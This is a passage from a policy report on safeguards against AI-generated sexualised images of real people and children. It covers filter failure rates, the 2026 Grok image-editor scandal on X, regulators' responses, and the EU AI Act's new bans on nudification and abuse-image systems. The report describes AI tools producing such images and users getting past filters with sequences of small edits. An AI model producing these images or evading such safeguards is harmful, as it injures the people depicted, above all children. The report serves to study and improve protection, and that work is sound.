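| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| All images that were safe or blocked | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The bottom row is nearly the same for both modes, although the filters missed three times as large a share of the violating images in thinking mode. The model offset this by turning more of the harmful requests into harmless pictures. A regulator given only the overall figure could not tell how much protection came from the model and how much from the filters, which matters if another company licenses the model without the filters.

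If the two checks had failed independently in standard mode, about 20 images would have got past both. In fact, 27 did, so images that got past one check were more likely to get past the other. A provider therefore can't estimate how safe the whole system is by simply multiplying the error rates of its filters.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports separate results for sexual content. The main model's safeguards let through an unsafe image for 0.52 per cent of the sexual test prompts, compared with 2.07 per cent for version 2.0. These percentages are consistent with one failure in 193 prompts for the new version and four for the old. OpenAI acknowledges that none of the differences in the rate of unsafe images shown was statistically significant. With one failure in 193, the true rate for such prompts could plausibly be almost 3 per cent.

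The system blocked 89.1 per cent of the sexual prompts and answered only 10.4 per cent with a safe picture, whereas across all categories it produced a safe picture 77 per cent of the time.

Both cards mention that OpenAI runs several evaluations for "higher-risk categories around minors", but neither gives a separate result for prompts or uploads involving minors. They also omit how often the filters block harmless requests. A service that refused every request would get a perfect score on these tests, so a regulator would need both error rates to judge whether the filters work well enough for practical use.

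### Unequal detection and shared blind spots

Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main signal in OpenAI's abuse-image classifier caught about 61.3 per cent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, and between 84.5 and 90.3 per cent of those in the other racial groups. The signal was therefore between two and a half and four times as likely to miss an image of a Black child as an image of a child from another group. An average detection rate would have hidden this gap. OpenAI developed and tested the classifier with restricted data from NCMEC's past cases, and the gap could differ on another service.

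Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap, and argue that other classifiers probably have similar, undisclosed gaps. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images, with Thorn's and Google's by far the most common among those that platforms disclose. If many services use the same classifier, they will tend to miss the same children. A design requirement could make suppliers publish detection rates by age, sex and skin tone, and show that the gaps are narrowing.

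### What outsiders measured on Grok

Companies choose the prompts and graders for their own tests, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied what Grok actually produced after X introduced one-click image editing with it. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute, including about 23,000 of children.

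That is nearly 2,100 sexualised images of children a day, compared with the 10 abusive requests that the filter missed in the invented example. The comparison is rough, because not every sexualised image is illegal and an estimate from a sample has a margin of error. It also doesn't give a failure rate, since nobody outside the company knows how many requests Grok refused. But the numbers are far too large to blame on a few skilled users getting round a good filter.

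Outside testers would have to send a known number of requests to measure a failure rate. They could use the same lawful substitutes that developers use, and send the requests from ordinary accounts so that the provider couldn't prepare for the test.

### Defaults, limits and repairs

Besides filtering requests, a provider can change what its product allows. When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in 2025, it admitted people by invitation, restricted uploads of images showing a photorealistic person, blocked all video uploads and set stricter thresholds for content involving minors, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*. The first Sora also restricted uploads of faces and was open only to adults, according to the *Sora System Card*.

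A restriction on all realistic people avoids the hardest judgement in the sequence, which is whether someone is 17 or 19. It also blocks harmless uses, such as a grandfather animating his own portrait. A narrower rule would refuse changes to the body or clothing of anyone who might be a minor, and allow other edits. This preserves more harmless uses but depends on estimating age, so the provider should treat anyone whose age is in doubt as a child.

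Defaults matter because most people never change them. Sora let users create a "character" from their own likeness, see every video that included it and delete any they disliked. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* explains that users could also switch on stricter rules that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance. A more protective design would turn these rules on by default and let adults relax them for their own likeness. It would also apply teenage settings to each account until the service had good reason to believe the user was an adult.

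Limits on new accounts make it harder for someone to return after a ban. If a new account could make only 10 edits of people a day, the 299 tries in the earlier calculation would take a month, which would give the provider time to notice a pattern in the logs. The limit would also frustrate honest customers, such as someone with a hundred wedding pictures to retouch, so it could rise as the account builds a record of normal use.

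When misuse shows that a safeguard has failed, the provider of a hosted model can change the filter for everyone at once. It should search its logs for others who used the same gap and add the case to its permanent tests. It should also rerun the older tests, because a repair can weaken protection elsewhere. If the misuse continues, the provider may have to withdraw the feature.

### The privacy objection

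These safeguards require companies to collect and examine a lot of private information. An age check may involve a passport or a face scan, and a leak could connect a person's name to everything they asked an image generator to make. Scanning software inspects every uploaded photograph, including family pictures, and a stranger may see one that was flagged by mistake. People with good reasons to stay anonymous may stop using the service.

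Automatically scanning an uploaded photograph is less intrusive than scanning private messages between two people, because the user has already sent the photograph to the provider's computers for editing and the check doesn't give anyone new access to it. Human review is harder to defend. In the invented example, staff would look at about 10,000 harmless requests a day, some with pictures of undressed toddlers. Sending staff only the flags that a second classifier confirms would reduce that to about 500, and the provider could delete those pictures as soon as staff had cleared them.

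Age checks need a stronger justification because they collect information that the tool doesn't otherwise need. A provider can limit the intrusion by having another company check the document, pass on only whether the user is over 18, and delete the rest, although users have to trust that company to do so. Some check is hard to avoid for a service that sells sexual images to adults. The provider of a general photo editor can instead block all requests to undress people, which protects children in photographs whatever the uploader's age and so doesn't require an age check.

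## Switching off, restricting or withdrawing features

A provider can block every request to undress people and leave the rest of a photo editor working. It can go further and limit who may use the editor, close it in some countries, or remove it for everyone. Filters sometimes misclassify requests. Removing a feature avoids these errors but also takes it away from people who used it harmlessly.

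### From one blocked edit to a withdrawn model

The options run roughly from the narrowest to the widest:

| Restriction | What it stops | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Block one kind of edit, such as changes to clothing | That edit, for every user, when the software recognises it | Other sexualised edits, and requests that the software misreads |
| Turn the feature off by default | Casual use by people who never open the settings | Deliberate use by anyone who switches it on |
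| Limit it to paying or verified users | Free and anonymous use | The same edits by subscribers |
| Bar minors | Use by children whom the age check identifies | Adults altering photographs of children |
| Block it by country | Most use from inside that country | Use elsewhere, including on photographs of children in the blocked country |
| Remove the feature for everyone | All use through that product | Use of the same model through other products |
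| Withdraw the model | All use of a closed model | Use of existing copies of an open-weight model |

The restrictions are ordered by how much ordinary use each one prevents, which is a poor guide to how well it protects children. A block on changes to clothing is narrow, but if the filter works, it protects a girl in a holiday picture from every user of the product. A bar on minors stops teenagers from using the editor at all but leaves it open to adults.

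Turning a feature off by default achieves little when the person who wants to misuse it can turn it back on. It would achieve more if the person who posted the photograph controlled the setting. A social network could block other people from editing a picture until its owner allowed it, though someone could still save the picture and upload it as their own.

Charging for a feature deters people who act on impulse, and many fourteen-year-olds have no way to pay. It also gives the company a payment record that could help identify an offender. But the company then earns money from anyone who keeps misusing the feature.

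Even a complete country block on an image editor applies only to users in that country. A man abroad can still use the editor to alter a photograph of a girl who lives there, and the result can reach her school the same day.

### Grok's image editor

X tried several of these restrictions on Grok within a week in January 2026. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, one of Elon Musk's companies, and has been part of X since December 2024. Users can address it in a public reply, and its answer appears in the same thread.

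*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains why this arrangement made abuse easier. Someone who wanted a sexualised picture of a real person used to have to find a tool, obtain and upload a photograph, generate the image in private, and post it somewhere. On X, the photograph was often there already and Grok's public reply contained the finished image, so a single message could replace all four steps.

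On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) analysed 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. People in minimal attire appeared in 53 per cent of them, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. About 2 per cent of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. Half of that period came before the new feature, so sexualised images may already have been common on Grok's account, and the feature may have sped up an existing trend.

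AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* reports that users got these results with simple, direct requests, and that 83 per cent of the people making requests appeared to be male.

Two larger counts covered the days after the launch. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent of Grok's image posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used a broader definition that included men and children. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced in the 11 days to 8 January. With the help of AI software, it classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65 per cent) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to all the images gives an estimate of 3 million.

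The centre's estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in its sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for mistakes about age. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the centre did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented. Some of the adults may have asked for the edits themselves.

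Some later accounts go further than the centre's estimate. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but the centre estimated the number of sexualised images, not all of which are illegal.

*Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit that investigates online abuse, analysed a smaller collection of 1,625 abusive requests from 7 January and found that 72 per cent concerned images of women. The collection contained only abusive requests, so it cannot show how common abuse was among all requests.

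### The restrictions of January 2026

X began by limiting the feature to paying users on 9 January. AI Forensics found that verified accounts made 22 per cent of Grok's images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. It concluded that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

On 14 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The block applied to subscribers too. X also introduced geoblocking, which switches a function off depending on the user's location.

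Accounts differ on where the restrictions apply. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes a worldwide block on altered photographs, with geoblocking only for newly generated images of real people in revealing clothes. Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*, a law firm's summary, describes the ban on edits as limited to places where such images are illegal. In *Australia’s internet regulator launches second probe into X*, Rintoul quotes X's wording about edits, which contains no geographic limit and so supports the first account. The difference matters a good deal to children in countries with no law on sexualised edits that stop short of nudity.

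AI Forensics took another sample on 13 and 14 January and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent. Much of this fall must have come before the announced block or just as it began, so X may have added safeguards earlier without announcing them. The subscription limit may also have contributed.

These changes did not remove existing images. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the centre's sample were still public on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. One of them was made from a selfie that a child took before school. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it.

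The new restrictions also applied to only one feature on X. A week later, AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported that people could still make far more explicit images on Grok's own website and app than on X.

### Whether the block held

The most detailed later evidence comes from Fontana and colleagues, who studied Grok's public replies on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They used ten accounts to visit Grok's replies page at random times each day and record the latest conversations. They collected about 2 million conversations, of which 51,477 contained an image that Grok had generated. They could still retrieve the images from 50,041 of these.

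An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. A member of the team then read every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of all the conversations the team could analyse. In 57 of these the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and leaving them out lowers the share to 2.94 per cent. The true share could be higher, because X or the users may have deleted some of the missing images for being abusive, but it would stay below 6 per cent even if all of them were abusive.

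Many of the confirmed cases involved changes to clothing, which X had said in January it was blocking. They appeared throughout the five weeks, usually in a low single-digit percentage of each day's image conversations and once in just over 6 per cent, so the block was consistently letting some of these changes through.

Like the centre's count, the study leaves out requests that Grok refused, so it cannot show how often the block worked. The team also did not record the ages of the people in the images. It estimated that nearly a quarter of them were private individuals, but its software identified people's public roles correctly only about half the time.

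The 1,526 cases of misuse came from 839 accounts, and the nine most active were responsible for a fifth of them, an average of more than 30 each in the sample alone. X could have suspended those nine accounts, and if the subscription limit was still in force, it also had their payment details.

Many of the requests were for small changes that look harmless on their own. Blocking one named kind of edit is a weak defence against a series of such changes, because users can produce a similar picture with other edits. Fontana and colleagues recommend that safeguards assess the whole conversation, including the original photograph and any earlier edits.

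Journalists also found problems, although their evidence is harder to date. In June 2026, WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). This shows that xAI was still hosting such images, but users could have made some of them before January. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports Reuters' finding that Grok still sexualised pictures of people even when told they had not consented. The article appeared in October but doesn't date the tests, so it is weak evidence about Grok's behaviour that autumn.

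### What regulators did

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest and most broadly, with Indonesia blocking access to Grok on 10 January and Malaysia the next day. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026), a short entry in a database of AI incidents, records that new safety measures later led to some bans being lifted. Blocking a whole service stops harmless uses along with abusive ones, but it gives the company a reason to negotiate.

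In Australia, eSafety wrote to X about Grok's safeguards and said it would order the removal of images that met the legal threshold. The reports it received about Grok had risen from "almost none to several" over a couple of weeks. In the same period, Grok produced millions of sexualised images. Complaints were a very poor measure of the problem because most of the people pictured probably never knew about the images or did not know whom to tell.

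In mid-January eSafety opened an investigation under its 2024 standard's duty to prevent abuse outputs. "Clearly this has been happening," Commissioner Inman Grant told The Nightly. A separate eSafety investigation into X, which began in October 2025, was still open that month, as was X's court challenge.

eSafety had already shown that enforcement could make a service leave a market. Its action in 2025 led some of the nudification services most widely used to create AI-CSAM to withdraw from Australia. Those companies offered little else, so leaving the country was a simple way to comply. X, by contrast, could restrict the editor and keep the rest of its business.

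Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). It welcomed the measures X announced on 14 January but continued investigating. On 3 February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for the investigation (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). In this investigation, Ofcom could therefore examine what X did about Grok's images on its platform, but could not hold xAI to account for the more explicit images that Grok's own website could produce.

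Ofcom then planned its own tests, which few regulators do. In February and March, its researchers were to use accounts and devices Ofcom controlled to examine how X and Grok behaved. Fontana and colleagues were collecting their sample from outside at about the same time.

By October 2026 the British investigation had narrowed. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that some accounts without a verified age could still access pornography on X in certain conditions. X fixed this at once when Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom set aside the part of the investigation about protecting child users from harmful content. It said the fault was not directly related to the Grok reports that had prompted the investigation. The part about illegal content continued, and Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, the formal step before a finding against a company. If Ofcom finds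 a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, it can also ask a court to block access to the service.

The EU's investigation comes closest to addressing design. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 26 January, the European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had done so for Grok, and whether X had sent it a special risk assessment before adding functions that critically changed the platform's risks.

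Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X could not lawfully leave Grok out, because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it. If the Commission agrees, a company will find it harder to add an image editor to a platform and treat it as another company's product. The case was still undecided on 3 December 2026, the week an EU ban on nudification tools took effect.

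In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX on 23 November 2026, according to Barmann's *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (2026). The two attorneys general argue that Musk's companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026). Their claim covers how the companies built the product as well as how quickly X removed the images.

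xAI has put the blame on a user in at least one case. In July it sued a South Carolina man who it alleges used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that the company was at the same time defending lawsuits that blamed the tool. Both kinds of claim can succeed, since a user can commit a crime with a product whose maker failed to take reasonable care.

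### Orders and choices

X made its main changes to the feature without a legal order in Britain or the EU, where neither investigation had reached a decision:

| Step | Date | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Some nudification services leave Australia | 2025 | Enforcement action by eSafety |
| X limits Grok's image feature to subscribers | 9 January 2026 | X's own decision, under public and political pressure |
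| Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | 10 and 11 January 2026 | Government orders |
| X blocks edits that put real people in revealing clothing | 14 January 2026 | X's own decision, with investigations open or threatened |
| X closes gaps in its checks on access to pornography | By October 2026 | X's response to concerns that Ofcom raised |

X's decision to block certain image edits on 14 January was voluntary only in a loose sense. Two countries had already blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened a case, and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had warned that X could lose the "right to self-regulate". But because the decision was X's own, the company chose the wording and could reverse the block at any time. No outside body had defined which edits the block had to stop or how often it could fail, whereas an order could set a test and a penalty for failing it.

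### Civitai, Character.AI and Meta

Civitai, a site where users share image models, banned models and images of real people in May 2025, citing new laws and pressure from its payment processors. Users had been sharing fine-tuned models that reproduced the likeness of particular people, many of them famous women. The ban covered adults as well as children, and harmless portraits as well as sexual images, so moderators did not have to guess how someone would use a model after downloading it.

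In July 2025, 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models banned by Civitai to another hosting site. The ban stopped Civitai from supplying the models but could not remove the copies people had kept. It probably made the models harder for newcomers to find, but the number of re-uploads doesn't measure how many people gave up looking.

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Parents had sued the company over the deaths of teenagers who had used the service. The company cited questions from regulators and press reports about how such chats might affect teenagers. It first limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, introduced age checks, and kept other features, such as making videos and stories.

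Meta announced a similar pause in January 2026. Teenagers would lose access to AI characters on all its apps until a new version with parental controls was ready, but they could still use its general AI assistant. The pause applied to users who had given a teenager's birthday and those Meta's software identified as likely teenagers. Meta presented the change as part of building a better version, but it came after public criticism of its chatbots' conversations with children and shortly before a trial in New Mexico over child safety on its platforms.

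Neither announcement included a measure of harm that outsiders could check again later. Counting the teenagers who lost access would be easy, but it would not show whether they were safer or whether they had moved to another chatbot.

Age limits also suit these products better than they suit a photo editor, because in a chat the child at risk is the one using the service.

### How quickly the restrictions worked

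A company can remove a feature far faster than a regulator can complete an investigation. X limited Grok's editor 11 days after launch and announced the clothing block five days later, while Ofcom's case was still open after nine months. The centre estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in those 11 days, an average of about 273,000 a day. At that rate, switching the editor off after two days would have prevented nearly 2.5 million of them.

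Removing images that are already online is slower than withdrawing a feature. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed similar images reported for copyright infringement. Withdrawing a feature prevents new images but doesn't help people whose pictures are already online, so a provider also has to find and delete those.

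### Whether misuse moved elsewhere

Grok's own website and app were the nearest alternatives to the editor on X, and AI Forensics showed that they could still produce explicit images after X tightened its rules. Nobody has shown how many people switched to them. Researchers could follow public replies on X, but only xAI can see what people generate in private sessions.

Many other services were also available. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites known to host sexual deepfakes or similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that 50 members, 46 of them women, were depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Many of these cases involved a page linking the politician's name to a nudification tool, or an old search result. Only eight members appeared in sexualised fakes that were still online.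 The researchers conclude that most of this harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. Their audit covers adult politicians, but someone with a photograph of a child can use the same sites.

Fontana and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, which found that a new American law did not suppress activity on three forums where people made fake sexual images.

A restriction can still be worthwhile even if some offenders move to other tools. When X's editor refuses, a determined offender can go to another site, but he then has to find a tool, upload the picture, and post the result himself. Someone who joined in because he saw a trend on his screen may not bother. Anyone who does switch also loses the audience that came with a public reply. Regulators most need to know how many people drop out at each step, but no study of Grok has measured this.

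### Why a fall in the numbers proves little

The drop from half of Grok's images to less than a tenth doesn't prove that the restrictions worked, because several things changed during the same two weeks and the trend might have faded anyway. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, written during the surge, predicted that the requests would probably "peter out" as people lost interest and removals caught up.

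The subscription limit also changed who was making the images. Suppose that 10 per cent of verified users' images had shown people in minimal attire all along, compared with 61 per cent of everyone else's. Since verified users made 22 per cent of the images, the overall share would have been about half. Excluding everyone else would have cut that share to 10 per cent, even without a filter. The true figure for verified users was probably higher, but the two samples cannot rule out 10 per cent.

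A share can also fall while the number of victims rises, if the total number of images grows fast enough. The published figures of 53, 10 and 3 per cent are not directly comparable, because they measure different things. AI Forensics counted images of people in minimal attire, who could be consenting adults or people who don't exist. Fontana and colleagues counted conversations in which someone asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received it. They have no comparable figure from before January, so it is unclear how large an improvement their 3 per cent represents.

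Better evidence would have to be planned before the switch-off. Testers could send the same lawful substitute requests every day, before and after the change, to distinguish changes in the tool's behaviour from changes in public interest. A company could introduce a restriction in some countries a week earlier than in others and compare the number of abusive requests and finished images in each. To look for displacement, researchers would also need to track visits to nudification sites and reports from victims over the same weeks. A regulator could require a provider to keep the necessary records from the launch of an editor, since it is unlikely to start collecting them during a scandal.

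## Laws that prohibit a tool because of how it is designed

In the EU, companies can no longer decide for themselves which image edits their AI tools will refuse, as X did for Grok in January 2026. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban applies to tools built to do this and to general tools whose providers have done too little to prevent it, so a company can break the law through its product's design before anyone reports an image.

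The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act did not contain the ban, which lawmakers added later. The Grok scandal began the month after the proposal, and Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, describe it as a crucial opportunity to test whether existing EU law could deal with such images. In March 2026 the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each included a version of the ban in their negotiating positions, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament approved the final package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The vote is a poor measure of support for the ban because the same package postponed many of the AI Act's other duties.

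### The two prohibitions

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) inserts two new points into Article 5, the AI Act's list of forbidden practices.

Point (ba) covers AI systems that create or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable real person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity. The person's consent makes the image lawful, but only if it is explicit and covers that particular image. A girl who posts a holiday picture has not given such consent.

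The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, help courts interpret these terms. Recital 12 lists the genitals, pubic area, anus, and exposed buttocks or female breasts as intimate parts. An image is realistic if the person in it looks or sounds credible, even in an absurd setting, but cartoons don't count as realistic.

Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive. The definition includes depictions of sexually explicit conduct by a child or someone who appears to be one, and depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. The material doesn't have to show an identifiable person, so the point also covers images of invented children, and consent is irrelevant.

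A nudified photograph of a schoolgirl can fall under both points. This overlap is useful because the directive's definition refers to sexual organs, so it may not include a fake that shows only her breasts. Point (ba) covers such a fake and requires no proof of a sexual purpose.

An edit that puts the same girl in a bikini and a suggestive pose may fall under neither. Recital 12 expressly excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, and it makes no exception for pictures of children. X's block on revealing clothing therefore went further than the ban requires. Many of the Grok images that AI Forensics counted in January showed people in minimal attire and would probably fall outside the ban too.

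Article 5(1b) adds an exception for harmless edits to pictures that are already intimate, such as changing the background, adding a heading or adjusting the brightness, as long as the tool doesn't expose more of the body or alter the sexual activity. This exception applies only to point (ba), so it doesn't cover a tool that brightens a genuine abuse photograph. A provider may therefore need to check uploads against hash lists even if its tool never undresses anyone.

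Point (bb) has a different exception, for people who have a defence under national law. Recital 13 gives two examples, police work and testing whether a system complies with the ban. But the defence must exist in the country concerned, so the Regulation alone does not allow a developer to generate abuse images as a test.

### From purpose to safeguards

Article 5(1a) sets out when a provider breaks the law by supplying a system. A regulator can work through it in four steps:

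1. Is the forbidden material the system's intended purpose? If it is, the provider may not supply the system, and the remaining questions don't arise.
2. If not, do the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features make that material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome"?
3. Can users get that outcome without significant technical modification?
4. Does the system lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the outcome reliably, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about?

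When producing the material is not the tool's intended purpose, the provider is in breach only if the answer to each of the last three questions is yes.

The AI Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, including in its instructions and advertising. If a company advertises an app for undressing classmates, the advertisement is evidence of that purpose. If the company renames the app an "outfit preview" and changes nothing else, the regulator can look at what the app does instead.

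A tool for making nude pictures of consenting adults can still be lawful. Under Recital 12, its provider should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted, and a checkbox for the uploader would hardly be enough. The provider would also have to prevent the tool from making nude pictures of children, which no consent can make lawful.

The word "reproducible" seems to exclude flukes, but the Regulation does not specify how often a tool must produce a forbidden image to meet that standard. If an image-editing tool produces one in a thousand tries, one lawyer could call it a fluke, while another could argue that it is reproducible because a computer can make a thousand tries in an afternoon.

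Recital 12 also makes clear that providers may keep developing the technical ability to generate and alter images. They break the law if they place a system on the market or put it into service without adequate protection. A closed model that could generate forbidden images can therefore remain lawful if it has good safeguards.

### Which safeguards are enough

The European Union lists possible safeguards in recital 12, including cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, and detecting abuse. Providers don't have to use all of them. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's briefing, advises companies to prioritize filtering training data, classifiers for inputs and outputs, and content moderation.

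A safeguard must be reasonable for the particular system. It is adequate only if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the forbidden images or sufficiently reduces their likelihood. The provider must account for foreseeable ways to bypass it without significant technical modification.

On a strict reading, this means a company cannot defend itself just by showing that its filters are as good as everyone else's. If the best filters available still let too many images through, the company would have to restrict or withdraw the feature. The company could respond that safeguards only have to be "reasonable", and the recital doesn't specify whether reasonableness or effectiveness takes priority. For a photo editor that undresses children, effectiveness should take priority, because the company can always refuse to edit bodies and clothing.

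Marking pictures as AI output is a separate duty under the AI Act and will not satisfy the ban, since a marked fake still humiliates the person in it. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that providers of older image generators also had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output.

### Four invented products

The test gives clear answers for some products and not for others:

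| Product | Built to make forbidden images? | Foreseeable and reproducible as supplied? | Adequate safeguards? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudification app | Yes | No need to decide | No need to decide | Banned |
| General photo editor with strong filters | No | Yes, if the filters were off | Yes | Allowed |
| The same editor without the filters | No | Yes | No | Banned |
| Open-weight model that needs fine-tuning first | No | Probably not | Uncertain | Probably allowed, but the fine-tuned version is banned if someone supplies it for this purpose |

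Blocking photographs of children would not make the nudification app legal, because the provider would still be supplying a tool for making nude images of adults without their consent.

The editor with strong filters checks uploads, prompts and finished pictures and blocks requests to undress anyone, and its provider closes the accounts of users who keep trying. A single forbidden image would probably not put the provider in breach, because under recital 12 safeguards need only sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such images. The provider would be in a much weaker position if it left a reported gap in the filters open for months, because a product that was lawful at launch can become unlawful if its provider neglects it.

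The unfiltered editor is banned even if it runs on exactly the same model and its developers never wanted anyone to misuse it. In this part of the test, the ban works as a design requirement with a very heavy penalty. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reads the ban as applying only to the part of a general system that generates the forbidden content. On that reading, the provider could switch off edits to people and keep offering the tool for landscapes.

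The comparison also shows why evidence from testing is so important, since the two editors look identical from the outside until somebody sends a harmful request. Köver mentions that people can still get round OpenAI's and Google's filters, so the largest providers will also need to show that their safeguards are good enough.

### Released weights

In a hypothetical case, the developer of an open-weight model filters sexual content out of the training data, and the model cannot produce a nude as released. Someone else then fine-tunes it on sexual images. Köver explains that a person who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result as a new system. The person who supplies the altered version as a nudification tool therefore breaks the law because of the tool's purpose.

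The original developer's position is less certain. A marked-up copy of the AI Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke shows that the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't extend to systems that fall under Article 5, so releasing a system openly is no defence. But Article 5 prohibits certain AI systems, and the Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system once someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, doubts that the ban clearly covers someone who distributes only the weights, the model's trained parameters.

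A developer that publishes weights together with a ready-made interface would find it harder to argue that it had not supplied a system. Recital 12 also mentions open-source releases when it discusses how providers should correct misuse, which would make little sense if the ban could not cover any open release.

Even if a release counts as a system, the developer's duty depends on whether fine-tuning is a "significant technical modification". "Significant" could refer to the effort involved, in which case a few hours of further training on a home computer would be insignificant, and the developer would have to make the model resist it. It could also refer to the change in the model. Fine-tuning would then nearly always be significant, because it alters the trained parameters, and the developer would be responsible only for what the model could do on release.

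The reading based on effort fits the technical evidence better, since the Sprigatito experiment showed how easily fine-tuning adds a missing concept. But this reading could make it unlawful to release nearly any open-weight image model that can draw people, because no known method makes these models resist such training. Lawmakers would surely have discussed a step that large more openly, so the narrower reading is more likely to prevail.

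Supporters of the ban disagreed about this before it took effect. In April, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, asked lawmakers to cover only systems without adequate safeguards and not to endanger open-source development. According to Köver, the group feared that making developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse research and leave the market to a few large companies. Shultz and colleagues, whose October audit looked for deepfakes of European politicians, wanted the rules to cover both the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" pages, which present a named person's biography or portrait beside a link to a nudification tool. They found such pages for 22 members of the European Parliament. Gateway pages contain no AI system of their own, so the ban on supplying systems probably doesn't cover them.

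### The person who uses the tool

Article 5(1a) also limits the ban on use to deployers who use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. This includes someone who bypasses the safeguards of a lawful tool to do this. It excludes someone who generates an intimate image by accident, and a business that uses an image editor with weak safeguards to retouch pictures of furniture.

Alexandersson writes that the ban also applies to private individuals. That is hard to reconcile with Article 2(10) of the AI Act, which exempts people from deployers' obligations when they use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity". A boy who nudifies a photo of a classmate at home is probably exempt, though his claim may be weaker if he sells the pictures.

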